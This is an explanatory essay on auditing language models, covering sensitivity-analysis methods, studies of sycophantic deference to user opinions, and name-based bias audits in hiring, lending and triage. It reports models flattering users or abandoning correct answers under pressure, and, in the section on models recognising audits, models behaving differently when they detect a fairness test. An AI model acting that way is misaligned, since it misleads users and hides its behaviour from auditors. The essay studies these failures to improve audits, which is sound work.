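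In *On one dimensional weighted Poincaré inequalities for global sensitivity analysis*, Heredia, Joulin and Roustant (2024) instead fit the weight to the input's estimated main effect, if that effect always rises or always falls. Fitting it to the true main effect would bring the bound for the steep curve down to exactly 1. The method wouldn't help with an input like identity in the loan model, which has no main effect to fit.

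### Why text falls outside the theorem

The theorem applies only to inputs that vary continuously over an unbroken range. Roustant and colleagues show why with an input that is uniform over two separate intervals, 0 to 1 and 2 to 3, and a function that equals 0 on the first and 1 on the second. The slope is zero everywhere the input can fall, but the variance is 0.25, so no constant makes the inequality true.

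A factor whose value is one of two names is the same case with each interval shrunk to a point. Suppose $x$ on the steep curve can only be 0 or 1. The slope at both points is about 0.0009, so the formula for a uniform input would give a "bound" of 0.0000003, even though the true index is 1.

An auditor could satisfy the theorem's conditions by averaging squared slopes along the line between the two names' embeddings, but the result, like that of integrated gradients, would depend on mixtures of names that never appear in a prompt. Even a number such as income reaches the model as digits, so a backward pass gives derivatives with respect to the digits' embeddings, not income itself. *On weighted Poincaré inequalities for multivariate Liouville distributions* (Heredia, 2026) extends the theorem's bounds to some correlated inputs, but these must still have a continuous distribution.

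### A total index as the variance of local effects

With text, the auditor can use changes in the score directly. A factor's local effect at one prompt is the score minus the average score over all of that factor's levels, with the rest of the prompt fixed. The numerator of the total index is the variance of these local effects across prompts. In the loan model, identity's local effect is always +8 or −8, so the variance is 64, as before. A single local test is therefore not enough, because it gives only one of the observations that a global audit summarises.

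Minimal pairs also reveal interactions. When a factor has two equally likely levels, switching it changes the output by an amount that may vary across prompts. A quarter of the variance of that change is the part of the factor's total effect that comes from interactions. Switching quality always changes the loan score by 40 points, so the variance and the interaction part are both zero. Switching identity changes the score by +16 or −16, which gives a variance of 256 and an interaction part of 64.

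Gradient attributions are harder to convert to Sobol' indices. In *GRALIS*, Fanale (2026) combines integrated gradients with masking and proves an exact match with Sobol' indices for affine functions (a constant plus a weighted sum) of independent inputs, but the match fails when inputs interact. In the loan model, integrated gradients with a baseline of zero on all four codes attribute +4 or −4 points to identity in every prompt, because they split the interaction between identity and format. The variance of those attributions is 16, a quarter of identity's true total effect.

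### What each method costs

This table counts model calls for two-level inputs. For gradients, it gives the equivalent number of ordinary calls.

| Method | 8 inputs | 100 inputs | 10,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-matrix method, 1,000 rows | 10,000 | 102,000 | 10,002,000 |
| Morris screening, 20 trajectories | 180 | 2,020 | 200,020 |
| Randomised regression, 3-point effect | 14,000 | 21,000 | 32,000 |
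| ProxySPEX | 48 to 192 | 1,300 to 5,300 | 270,000 to 1,060,000 |
| SPEX | more than the full grid | about 20,000 | about 40,000 |
| Gradient at one prompt | up to 6 | up to 6 | up to 6 |
| Gradients averaged over 500 prompts | up to 3,000 | up to 3,000 | up to 3,000 |

With eight two-level factors, testing every combination takes only 256 calls and gives every index exactly if the score has no randomness, so most of these methods are unnecessary at that size.

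The regression row assumes a yes/no score with an approval rate near 50%. It shows how many calls are needed for an 80% chance of detecting a 3-percentage-point average effect after a Bonferroni correction for testing every input. The number of calls grows with the number of inputs only because the correction gets stricter.

The two sparse-interaction methods depend on more assumptions. For ProxySPEX, Butler and colleagues used between 2 and 8 times $n \log_2 n$ masked versions for $n$ inputs, a rule they took from the theory of recovering sparse signals and call a heuristic. The SPEX figures depend on the assumption that the number of strong interactions stays the same as the prompt gets longer. Neither assumption has much support at 10,000 inputs. Kang and colleagues describe SPEX as scaling to a little over 1,000 inputs, and they warn that even SPEX may need too many calls for many uses.

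Gradients are the only method in the table whose compute doesn't grow with the number of inputs. According to Kucherenko and Iooss, a backward pass gives all the derivatives for at most 4 to 6 times the compute of running the model. *Gradient-based Active Learning with Gaussian Processes for Global Sensitivity Analysis* (2026) uses derivative-based measures instead of Sobol' indices because of high-dimensional problems. But someone who can only run the model, without a backward pass, has to nudge each numeric input in turn, which takes about 5 million runs for 500 settings of 10,000 inputs.

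Suppose a supplier charges $1 per million tokens and each prompt and answer together use 1,000 tokens. Each call then costs a tenth of a cent, and the two-matrix method costs $10 for 8 inputs, $102 for 100 and about $10,000 for 10,000. If the inputs are the words of a single prompt, the last figure is too low. A 10,000-word prompt uses at least ten times as many tokens per call, so explaining one answer would cost at least $100,000.

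### How each method goes wrong

Estimates of small indices are noisy. *Learning to Choose* (2026), which tests an automated system for choosing sensitivity methods, used a function with 15 inputs. With 25,000 samples, the estimated first-order and total indices of eight inputs were negative in all three sessions, an obvious sign of noise because true indices can't be negative. Jansen's formula can't give a negative total index, which makes its upward bias with randomly sampled answers harder to notice.

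More samples make it easier to tell inert inputs from those that have an effect. Portone and colleagues proved that, with $N$ samples, the error in their binned first-order estimates shrinks in proportion to $1/N$ when the true index is zero, but only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$ when it isn't. Ten times as many samples therefore cut the error tenfold for inert inputs and about threefold for the others.

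Very skewed scores need more samples before the rule for discarding small estimates is safe. In simulations by Portone and colleagues, 1,000 samples were enough when the score's skewness was 6.3, but a skewness of 20 required 10,000. A yes/no score reaches a skewness of 20 when one answer occurs about once in 400 prompts, as refusals might.

Testing 10,000 inert inputs at the 5% level would produce about 500 false alarms. The Bonferroni correction prevents nearly all of them but makes small effects harder to detect. With 10,000 yes/no answers, the smallest detectable effect rises from 2.8 percentage points for one test to 4.3 for 100 tests and 5.4 for 10,000 tests.

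Randomised regression detects only the interactions it has terms for, and 10,000 inputs have about 50 million pairs, too many to include. Morris screening can miss interactions too. With 20 trajectories, it has about a 12% chance of missing an effect that appears in one in ten settings, and an 82% chance of missing one that appears in one in a hundred.

The usual accuracy check for masking methods uses new masked versions of the prompt, so a formula from SPEX or ProxySPEX can pass it and still mispredict the scores of complete applications. Testing the formula on prompts with natural replacements would be more convincing.

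Averaging gradients over 500 prompts removes their dependence on one baseline but doesn't fix saturation. If the only possible values on the steep curve are 0 and 1, averaging over a million prompts would give the same wrong answer as using one. Fanale cites a benchmark in which gradient methods and masking methods each did better on different tests of faithfulness. An auditor who can run both could run the model on the actual replacement when their results differ.

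### A staged audit

Because the methods that need less computation mainly fail by missing effects, an auditor can reasonably use them to narrow the list and save the more reliable methods for the remaining factors. The auditor first has to decide how small a factor's effect must be to drop it. Roustant and colleagues give 5% of the variance as an example threshold, which is far too lenient for a loan audit. In the loan model, 5% of the variance is 25 squared points, so a two-level factor could be dropped even though it changes every applicant's score by 10 points.

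Starting from the equivalence margin is a better way to set the threshold. A two-level factor that changes every score by $m$ points contributes $m^2/4$ squared points to the variance, so a margin of 2 points gives a threshold of 1 squared point, or 0.2% of the variance.

Here is how an audit of 100 two-level factors could work when the auditor can read a score without randomness, such as the log-odds:

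1. *Group.* Put the factors into ten groups and estimate each group's total index by redrawing all its factors together. With 500 rows, this takes $500 \times 11 = 5{,}500$ calls. If the factors are independent, no factor's total index can exceed that of its group, so a low result clears the whole group. Suppose four groups remain.
2. *Screen.* Run 20 Morris trajectories on the 40 remaining factors, which takes $20 \times 41 = 820$ calls, and keep those with large mean absolute effects. Suppose eight remain.
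3. *Estimate.* Run all 256 combinations of these eight factors 20 times, setting the other 92 at random each time. This takes 5,120 calls and gives the average signed effects, the total indices and the interactions.
4. *Confirm.* For the two most worrying factors, write 1,000 minimal pairs each from new applications, which takes 4,000 calls.

The total is 15,440 calls, compared with 102,000 for the two-matrix method on all 100 factors. The reduction depends on most factors being inert. If every group passes the first step, the auditor has used 5,500 calls to find that grouping doesn't help.

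Factors the auditor has a specific reason to worry about, such as the applicant's name and the officer's remark, should go straight to the third step, because a screening method that misses one in eight rare effects is acceptable for punctuation but not for race.

The first two steps work badly with randomly sampled answers. With the noise variance of 100 from the earlier example, 500 comparisons leave a standard error of about 6 squared points, which is far too large for a threshold of 1. In that case, the auditor should instead randomise all the factors and fit a regression with terms for the interactions that seem most likely.

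The last step needs new applications because choosing the largest estimates exaggerates them. If 100 factors have no effect and each estimate has a standard error of 1 point, the largest estimate will be about 2.7 points on average. The pairs should also cover every level of any factor that interacted with the one under test.

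## What audits find about stated opinions

The officer's opinion in the invented loan model is either unfavourable or favourable, and changing it from the first to the second adds 12 points. Real remarks also vary in whether the officer sounds sure or hesitant, gives a personal view or passes on a colleague's, and asserts something or asks about it. Audits from 2025 and 2026 have varied all of these, and most models leaned towards the stated opinion. Researchers disagree more about how much of that leaning is a fault than about whether it occurs.

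### Turning an opinion into a factor

An auditor needs to test favourable remarks, unfavourable remarks and a neutral prompt. If a favourable remark raises the score by 2 points compared with no remark, and an unfavourable one lowers it by 10, the model is mostly deferring to criticism. An auditor who tested only the two opinions would see a 12-point gap but wouldn't know that the unfavourable remark caused most of it. The neutral prompt can leave the remark out or replace it with one that expresses no view, such as "I read this one today". The replacement is a better control for the effect of adding text.

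A prompt can vary in confidence and grammatical person only if it expresses an opinion, so the auditor can't combine these factors with the neutral condition. The design is therefore nested, with one neutral prompt compared against every combination of direction, confidence and person. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025), for example, pairs first-person and third-person descriptions of people with the same expertise, so that an auditor can separate the effect of the expertise from the effect of who has it.

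Confidence mostly affects the score through its interaction with direction. Suppose a confident remark moves the loan score 9 points in the officer's direction and a hesitant one moves it 3. Confidence then raises the score when the officer is favourable and lowers it when the officer is not. If half the remarks are favourable and half unfavourable, confidence has an average signed effect of zero and a first-order index of zero. The auditor should instead report the gap between favourable and unfavourable remarks at each level of confidence, which here is 18 points for confident remarks and 6 for hesitant ones.

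### Questions, beliefs and convictions

Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) used a nested design of this kind in *Ask Don't Tell*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. They started with 40 debatable yes/no questions, such as whether couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds. They turned each question into five kinds of assertion: a plain statement, a first-person belief ("I believe"), a first-person conviction ("I am convinced"), and the same belief and conviction attributed to "the user". Each kind had one version affirming the claim and one denying it, so the 40 questions and their 400 assertions made 440 prompts.

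GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered each prompt ten times. Two of the same models, GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5, then graded every answer from 0 to 3 on excessive agreement, flattery, avoiding disagreement, alignment with the user's preferences and validation seeking, for a total between 0 and 15. A regression gave these coefficients, in log-odds of a higher sycophancy rating:

| Framing | Coefficient |
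|---|---|
| Question | −2.93 |
| Plain statement | −0.14 |
| Belief | 0.72 |
| Conviction | 0.82 |
| First person (beliefs and convictions) | 0.88 |
| "The user" (beliefs and convictions) | 0.66 |

The average assertion has a coefficient of 0.59, and replacing a question with an assertion multiplies the odds of a higher rating by about 34. Dubois and colleagues also report the gap as 24 percentage points on the rating scale. The other effects are much smaller. Changing a plain statement to a belief multiplies the odds by 2.4, changing "the user" to "I" by 1.25, and changing a belief to a conviction by 1.1.

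Dubois and colleagues conclude that sycophancy rises with the user's certainty. But I expect "I believe" to weaken a claim in ordinary English, and a plain statement already sounds fairly certain.

The larger jump comes from attributing the claim to a person at all, so the models may be responding more to whose claim it is than to how sure that person sounds.

The result for questions also follows partly from the grading method, because a question contains no opinion and so gives a grader little to count as agreement or alignment with the user's preferences. A model could give the same verdict on a claim whether the user asked about it or took a side, yet earn a higher rating only when the user took a side. Comparing affirmations with denials would show whether the verdict changes, but the analysis pools the two. Ratings also depended on the grader, with Sonnet 4.5's higher than GPT-5's by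 1.44 in log-odds, a larger difference than any between the kinds of assertion.

Dubois and colleagues then tested turning the user's assertion into a question before answering it. Without a remedy, assertions had a coefficient of 1.13. Telling the model not to be sycophantic lowered it to 0.51, having the model rephrase the assertion as a question first lowered it to 0.16, and having a separate model do the rephrasing lowered it to −0.55. Changing "I" to "the user" helped less than the plain instruction. The UK AI Security Institute's *Ask Don't Tell* summary advises developers to add the rephrasing step to their standing instructions, and users to ask questions instead of making assertions.

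Rewriting a stated opinion as a question makes the input neutral, but the model remains as sensitive to opinions as before. The rewrite could also remove evidence. If the officer writes "I'm convinced she will repay, I have checked her accounts", changing this to "Will she repay?" omits that the officer checked her accounts. The experiments used only questions without a correct answer, so they can't show whether this remedy makes factual answers better or worse.

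### Why equal pressure changes some answers and not others

With factual questions, an auditor can count how often an opinion turns a right answer into a wrong one. De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026), in *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*, show that this flip rate mixes two things. They gave models a true and a false answer to choose from and measured

$$S = \log P(\text{true answer}) - \log P(\text{false answer}).$$

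The value under a neutral prompt, $S_0$, is the *truth margin*. Pressure towards the false answer changes the value to $S_t$. A model that started out right flips if the pressure lowers the value by more than the truth margin, making $S_t$ negative.

Suppose a user's opinion lowers the margin by exactly 2 on every question, for two invented models:

| Question | Model A, before | Model A, after | Model B, before | Model B, after |
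|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | −1.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 1.0 | −1.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 6.0 | 4.0 |

Model A changes three out of five answers and model B changes one, although the opinion shifts both models by the same amount. A third model with margins of 5 or more could shift by 4 every time, twice as much as A or B, and never change an answer. It would have the lowest flip rate of the three, and its deference would show only on harder questions, where its margins are smaller.

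De Marez and colleagues tested 56 open models with 0.3 to 32 billion parameters, using only questions where the model preferred the true answer under a neutral prompt. Models flipped to the false answer 17% of the time when a very unsure user endorsed it, and the rate rose with the user's certainty to 24%, 34% and, for a very sure user, 47%. An expert's endorsement flipped 55% of answers, a random person's 46%, a reward for the false answer 33% and a majority opinion 21%. Five control prompts that added social context without endorsing an answer, such as saying that the user was a child or a professor, flipped fewer than 1%, so extra text and status alone had very little effect.

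The study also compared base models with the same models after *instruction tuning*, further training that teaches a model to follow requests. On the same items, tuning lowered the flip rate from 23.3% to 16.3%. Tuned models had the lower worst-case flip rate in 17 of 23 matched pairs, and five of the six exceptions had 4 billion parameters or fewer. Flip rates fell as size increased among tuned models but barely changed among base models, even though larger base models usually kept a higher margin after pressure.

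Tuning helped mainly by raising the truth margin, by a median of 10.75 in log-odds. It also made the raw shifts under pressure larger, by a median of 2.67, but tuned models have more extreme log-odds in general. When De Marez and colleagues measured the shifts relative to each model's own spread of margins, they found no reliable difference between base and tuned models. Tuned models therefore seem to flip less because they start out more confident in the true answer. If so, training a model to be less overconfident could make it easier to talk out of a right answer.

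The 28,704 paired observations come from only 87 questions, so they are weaker evidence than their number suggests. The overall drop in flip rate holds when the analysis resamples questions but not when it resamples pairs of models. The study also tested each kind of pressure separately, so it can't show whether, for example, confidence matters more when it comes from an expert.

### More wordings, and correct opinions

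*Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2026) tested 14 open models on 42,608 factual questions, adding correct and incorrect user opinions in 21 framings. Averaged over topics, incorrect opinions turned 19.5% of right answers wrong, while correct opinions turned 52.8% of wrong answers right. Correct opinions also turned 4.5% of right answers wrong. Random sampling can't explain these errors because the models always picked their most likely words. The added text itself probably caused them, along with some of the other changes.

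Confidence mattered here as well, and so did the source of the opinion. Social pressure and claims about the user's expertise or authority changed accuracy by at most 2 percentage points within each group of framings. The most damaging prompt said "We think the answer is X" and then asked "What do we think the answer is?" When the opinion was incorrect, this prompt cut accuracy by 29 points to 28%, while the next worst cut it by 16 points. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that this framing may change the task. A model that takes the question literally should answer X, because the user has just said what "we" think.

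Larger models adopted incorrect opinions less often but were no better at correcting their own mistakes when the user offered another wrong answer. Being easily swayed was also different from being sensitive to wording. Qwen models had the largest gap between correct and incorrect opinions, but the framing affected them relatively little.

Patterns are hard to find in small studies. A five-day project in July 2026 tested 26 prompt variations on 14 models, using three evaluations that covered honesty, persuasion and sycophancy. Most effects were inconsistent across models and evaluations. The exception was hypothetical framing, which raised sycophancy. This effect was larger in less capable models, although a few weak Llama models accounted for much of that trend. Each evaluation had only two or three base prompts, so a quirk in one of them could easily produce an apparent effect. The project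 also changed only one dimension at a time, so it could not detect interactions between dimensions.

### When an opinion is evidence

All of these studies face the objection that a sensible listener sometimes should change their mind. Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, argue that a rational agent treats a user's opinion as a piece of evidence. Bayes' rule gives the size of the proper change:

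$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{opinion} \mid \text{claim true})}{P(\text{opinion} \mid \text{claim false})}.$$

Suppose a question has two possible answers and the user is right 70% of the time, independently of the model. The likelihood ratio for the user's opinion is $0.7/0.3$, or about 2.3. If the user disagrees with a model that is 60% sure of its answer, the model's confidence should fall to 39%, so it should switch answers. If the model is 99% sure, its confidence should fall only to 98%. If its confidence falls to 60% instead, it has overreacted badly, even though it keeps the same answer. When the user is only guessing, the ratio is 1 and neither model should change its confidence.

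*When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* counts a shift towards the user's opinion as sycophancy only if the shift also reduces the answer's epistemic integrity. To test for that, an auditor has to control how much evidence the opinion carries.

Audits can help separate deference to the user from rational updating by using opinions that carry almost no evidence. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) tested Google's PaLM models on plainly wrong sums and found that they agreed with a user who endorsed the sum, even when they could otherwise identify it as wrong. This is hard to defend as rational updating, but few real decisions have answers as clear as those to addition problems.

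Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026), in *Pander Score*, instead screened out prompts that contained new evidence. They wrote 32 prompts for each of 349 claims, from sceptical to convinced, and had two language models estimate the probability that each prompt and each reply expressed. For each claim they fitted

$$\text{logit}(c) = \alpha + \beta \, \text{logit}(v),$$

where $v$ is the user's apparent probability, $c$ is the model's, and logit means log-odds. The score is 100 times the average $\beta$. In conversation, flagship models of August 2026 ranged from 1 for Claude Fable 5, which is indistinguishable from zero, to 28 for GLM-5.2. At 28, a user who goes from 12% to 88% sure of a claim might move the reply from 36% to 64%.

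All 18 models scored higher when the user assigned a task that took the claim for granted. On these tasks, the flagships ranged from 17 to 70, and Claude Fable 5 scored 19. This matters for a loan officer, who is more likely to write "draft the approval for this reliable applicant" than to ask for a debate. The rankings are more trustworthy than the scores themselves, because conversational scores differed by 8 to 22 points depending on which of two models wrote the prompts. Botas and colleagues also note that a model too rigid to accept good evidence could score well.

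Another control checks whether the model is just repeating a word. In *Towards a Science of Evals for Sycophancy*, andrejfsantos (2025) found that a wrong opinion cut the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model from 75% to 41%. An unfinished opinion ("I think the answer is") lowered accuracy by only 1 point. Mentioning the wrong answer's label in an unrelated story lowered accuracy by 12 points more than the same story with a neutral word. Subtracting both effects leaves about 22 of the 34 points for sycophancy. This assumes that the effects add up, which nobody tested, and the result covers one small model.

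### The same opinion from someone else

If an opinion moves the model because it is evidence, the same opinion from another person with similar credentials should move it about as much. Atwell and colleagues compared prompts with no opinion, a named third party's opinion and the user's opinion. The tasks were forecasting how conversations end and judging whether actions are moral or culturally acceptable. These are three of the models' shifts, in log-odds:

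| Model | Third party's opinion, compared with none | User's opinion, compared with third party's | User's opinion, compared with none |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.323 | 0.075 | 0.398 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.083 | 0.069 | 0.152 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.079 | 0.624 | 0.551 |

About four fifths of GPT-4o mini's shift would also have happened if a third party had held the opinion, while all of Llama's shift depended on the opinion being the user's. Without the third-party comparison, the two models would have looked fairly similar. The comparison is imperfect because, as Atwell and colleagues note, quoting only one side may hint at the user's own view.

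Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. They attributed the same wrong answer to a user, an acquaintance, an expert, a reference work or a software tool. The models followed users more often than acquaintances, but followed credible sources far more often than users. They also followed a source more often when the prompt stated a higher accuracy for it (20%, 50% or 90%). When the user and a more credible source gave different wrong answers, models that changed their answer mostly switched to the source's answer.

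They also tested whether the models were flattering the user. Some prompts said that the user would see the answer, and others said that only a private grader would. The user's wrong opinion had a similar effect either way, and separate checks confirmed that the models identified who would see the answer. This is good evidence against flattery that occurs only when the user will see the answer. It doesn't rule out a habit of flattery that the models learned from training on people's approval and that now appears regardless of who sees the answer.

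### What happens when developers suppress deference

A model can get a low sycophancy score because it rarely accepts suggestions from anyone. In a further test by Shapira and colleagues, half of the suggestions were correct. Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time, which makes Opus 5 look much better. But Opus 5 looks much worse when the suggestions came from credible sources, because it adopted only 27% of them, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5. In two smaller open models, setting 1,000 weights to zero made the models defer less to users but also accept fewer corrections from reliable sources.

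Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, found a similar problem with training. They measured how often a model gave up a right answer under bare disagreement, and how often it corrected a wrong answer after seeing a relevant reference note. Training Llama-3.1-8B to hold firm on a fact-checking dataset lowered the rate of giving up right answers by 32.9 percentage points, but it also lowered the rate of correcting wrong ones by 53.7 points. This trade-off is common, but it did not appear on a set of questions about people and other entities, where the same kind of training lowered the first rate by 41.9 points and raised the rate of correction by 9.6.

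Ma and colleagues also presented the note as the user's own claim by putting "I think" before it. Average correction rates fell in all four models, for example from 59.8% to 44.7% in Gemma-3-4B. Models can thus give too little weight to a user's evidence, even though they can also give too much to a user's bare opinion.

The loan audit can test for both deference to the user and response to evidence. Each application would appear in nine versions, one with no remark and eight with a remark that varies in three ways: it is favourable or unfavourable, it comes from the loan officer using the model or from a colleague who has seen the same file, and it includes or omits "I have checked her accounts". When that sentence is omitted, the officer and the colleague know equally much, so the extra shift in the model's decisions when the remark comes from the officer measures deference. The extra shift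 when the sentence is included measures response to evidence. A lender that trains the model not to defer to the user should check that it still responds to evidence.

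## What audits find about identity

Most bias audits vary the identity of the person the model judges, such as a loan applicant. Abeliuk and colleagues call these third-person audits, and contrast them with audits that vary the identity of the user, such as a loan officer asking for the judgement. A model can pass one kind and fail the other. For example, it might score applicants from every group alike, yet give a woman more hesitant advice than a man when each asks how to negotiate a salary.

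A prompt can reveal a user's identity through a name, dialect or writing style, or an explicit statement such as "I go to church". A name or statement can also reveal an applicant's identity, but dialect can do so only if the applicant's file includes something they wrote. Some assistants keep a profile of the user, so a name given once can affect later answers.

Names are a natural choice for an audit because they are common in real files, but they signal more than one trait. Abeliuk and colleagues give the example of María Quispe, which indicates both ethnicity and social status in Chile. If a model responds to the name, the auditor can't tell from the name alone which of the two caused the response.

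### Names in hiring, lending and triage

Vohra and Ravikiran, whose test for a reversal between question formats is described at the start, also measured how names affect decisions in general. They used 12 invented profiles each of job applicants, borrowers and emergency patients, and gave every profile 40 names, five for each combination of four racial groups and two genders. They sent 40,726 requests to five models: Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra, Kimi K3, Qwen3.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In each request, they asked a model to rate one profile from 1 to 5, make a yes/no decision about it, or rank four profiles, with ties allowed.

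Four contrasts compare Black, Hispanic and Asian names with White names, and women with men. Across three fields and three formats, none of the 36 resulting differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple testing. In hiring, the models shortlisted 56% of applicants, and the rate for Black names was 0.2 percentage points lower than for White names (95% interval for the difference −0.5 to 0.2).

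The ratings are less conclusive. Black names received 0.047 points more than White names in hiring (0.002 to 0.092) and 0.045 points more in lending (0.016 to 0.074). The lending gap is three standard errors from zero, which would be convincing in a single test, but 36 independent tests have about a 9% chance of producing at least one gap that large by luck. Vohra and Ravikiran describe the advantage as below their threshold rather than zero, which seems right, especially since Lukk found a rating advantage in the same direction for charity claimants. When Vohra and Ravikiran let two of the models reason before answering, the hiring gap for those models shrank from 0.075 to 0.009 points.

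### How far to trust the null result

To check what their audit could detect, Vohra and Ravikiran planted disparities of known size in the triage rankings:

| Planted disparity | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

The audit clearly detected the two larger disparities but not the two smaller ones, and the disputed effects are small. In Lukk's audit, Black claimants gained 0.09 rating points, and Asian claimants ranked 0.067 positions behind White claimants.

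Stronger evidence comes from equivalence tests, which used Lukk's two effects as the margins. For hiring ratings, the tests ruled out an advantage for Black names larger than 0.084 points, just inside the 0.090 margin. For hiring rankings, the original sample was too small, so Vohra and Ravikiran collected 12,000 more ranked places after seeing the first estimate. The combined data ruled out a penalty against Black names larger than 0.052 positions. In lending and triage, the smallest ranking effects the audit could reliably detect were 0.132 and 0.232 positions, so it could easily have missed a penalty as large as Lukk's.

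These margins can only rule out effects as large as Lukk's, so a bias of 0.08 rating points would have passed even if it were large enough to matter. The ranking margin also came from Lukk's result for Asian claimants, although the test compared Black and White names.

Twelve profiles per field is also a small sample. If few of them were close calls, the tiny gap in shortlisting is weak evidence about applicants near the cut-off.

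When the same five models judged Lukk's original charity requests, the estimates had the same signs as Lukk's, although both intervals included zero. The two studies may therefore disagree because they used different requests, but this is still a conjecture.

### Order and a misleading gap

Being listed first improved a candidate's rank by 0.11 positions (0.03 to 0.18), or 0.094 standard deviations. The largest effect of race or gender on the rankings was 0.049 standard deviations. The difference was not statistically significant, so position mattered about as much as any identity, but not demonstrably more. Vohra and Ravikiran placed each group in each position equally often, which kept the order from creating a false gap between groups. An auditor who always listed White applicants first would have measured the effects of race and position together.

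A rerun of part of the hiring audit used two paraphrases of the instructions to check whether their wording mattered. Under one paraphrase, Black names appeared to lower ratings by 0.32 points (0.22 to 0.42), but this gap was false. It was more than three times the size of Lukk's rating effect and in the opposite direction.

The cause was the schedule that matched names to applications. It gave each application only some of the names, and Black names happened to go to weaker applications. Even under the original instructions, these applications averaged 2.96 points, compared with 3.39 for those with White names. When Vohra and Ravikiran compared names on the same applications, the effect of the new wording on the gap fell to −0.01 (−0.07 to 0.06). A new run that gave every application the same number of names from each group gave a similar result. The invented loan model produced the same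 kind of false gap when most of group A's applications were strong and most of group B's were weak.

### When a model recognises the audit

Some of the ranking prompts showed the same application four times, under names from four racial groups. When Vohra and Ravikiran asked the models to choose the purpose of such a request from a list, the models chose "a test of fairness or demographic bias" every time. When the question was open-ended, the models described the request as a fairness or bias test 89% of the time.

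Other prompts hid the comparison by giving the four names to applications of different quality. On the multiple-choice question, the models called 70% of these prompts fairness tests, but they also called 74% of similar prompts fairness tests when all the names came from one group, so the list of options was evidently prompting the answer. On the open question, they called only 2% of the disguised prompts fairness tests, and none of the prompts with a single application.

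The models gave all four candidates the same rank in every prompt where only the race suggested by the name differed. They also tied every set of applications that differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, and they called those prompts fairness tests just as often. The models may have noticed the test and hidden a preference, or they may have tied the candidates because the applications were otherwise identical. This experiment can't show which, because otherwise identical applications and an obvious test always occurred together.

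Lukk found the same pattern when each model divided $10,000 among several claimants. When the claims differed only in the race that the names suggested, the typical model split the money equally every time. When the claims also described different situations, it did so only 2% of the time, and the average gap between White claimants and other groups rose from $36 to $121. Lukk suggests that the models may recognise the audit, may have seen similar tests in training, or may be right to treat identical claims equally.

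Lukk argues that the pattern is specific to race and gender because the models rarely split the money equally when otherwise identical claims gave different causes for the need. But the cause of a need is arguably relevant to who should get help. Vohra and Ravikiran's comparison is more informative because it uses a hobby, which isn't relevant, and its result fits the simple explanation that models treat applications equally when nothing relevant differs. Some of the rise from $36 to $121 may also be noise, which increases the measured gap because Lukk averaged absolute values.

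*Value Leakage* (2026) gives more direct evidence that announcing a test changes a model's behaviour. Adding a sentence to each prompt saying that it was part of a model evaluation greatly reduced the measured bias in almost all the models shown. That bias came from the models' own values rather than from anyone's race or gender, so the size of the effect may differ in audits of identity. The result is still a good reason to test applications one at a time or to disguise the comparison.

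### Disparities in both directions

Other audits do find gaps, and many of the gaps found recently favour groups that have historically faced discrimination. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) had 14 models decide whether to call back job applicants, using 24,024 pairs of résumés that were identical except that one had a Black-associated name and the other a White-associated name. GPT-3.5 called back applicants with White-associated names 2.12 percentage points more often. An earlier field experiment at large US companies had found a gap of 1.6 points in the same direction. All the newer models either had no significant gap or favoured applicants with Black-associated names, by up to 3.01 points for Llama-3.1-8B. GPT-3.5 also favoured men, while most newer models favoured women.

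Gao and colleagues interpret this as a reversal between generations of models and suggest that changes in training after 2023 caused it. The trend among newer models is well supported, but the evidence for older models comes only from GPT-3.5, the one model in the sample from before 2024.

The model's decisions depended on the name far more often than the average gap suggests, because differences in opposite directions cancel out. Llama-3.1-8B gave different answers to the two résumés in 3,643 pairs, or 15% of the total. Since the net gap was 3.01 points, roughly 40% of those differences favoured the White-associated name. Perhaps the model responded to individual names as well as to the race they signal.

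Some of the changes could also be random. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, cite a study in which a clinical AI agent took different actions in 8.7% of pairs of identical runs.

In their own audit, Young and Matthews varied patients' race and sex by label or by name. The name version of their first study used at least two names per group. Their larger study covered 17 models in 24 configurations. None of its 1,386 comparisons remained significant after correction, and all differences in rated pain were equivalent to zero within one point on a 0-to-10 scale. The evidence on opioids is weaker because the first study could not exclude differences of about 20 percentage points. The choice of system mattered much more. The same White male patients received the higher opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses, depending on the configuration.

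Hiring audits may disagree partly because the text around the application differs. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) added details such as company names, descriptions of company culture and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. This produced gaps in interview rates of up to 12%, always in favour of Black and female candidates. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), inclusive language in a job advertisement led models to favour non-White candidates, while language about "cultural fit" put them at a disadvantage. The effect of identity therefore depends on context, much as it depended on format in the loan model. Vohra and Ravikiran used minimal prompts, so their null result doesn't cover employers that include a description of their culture.

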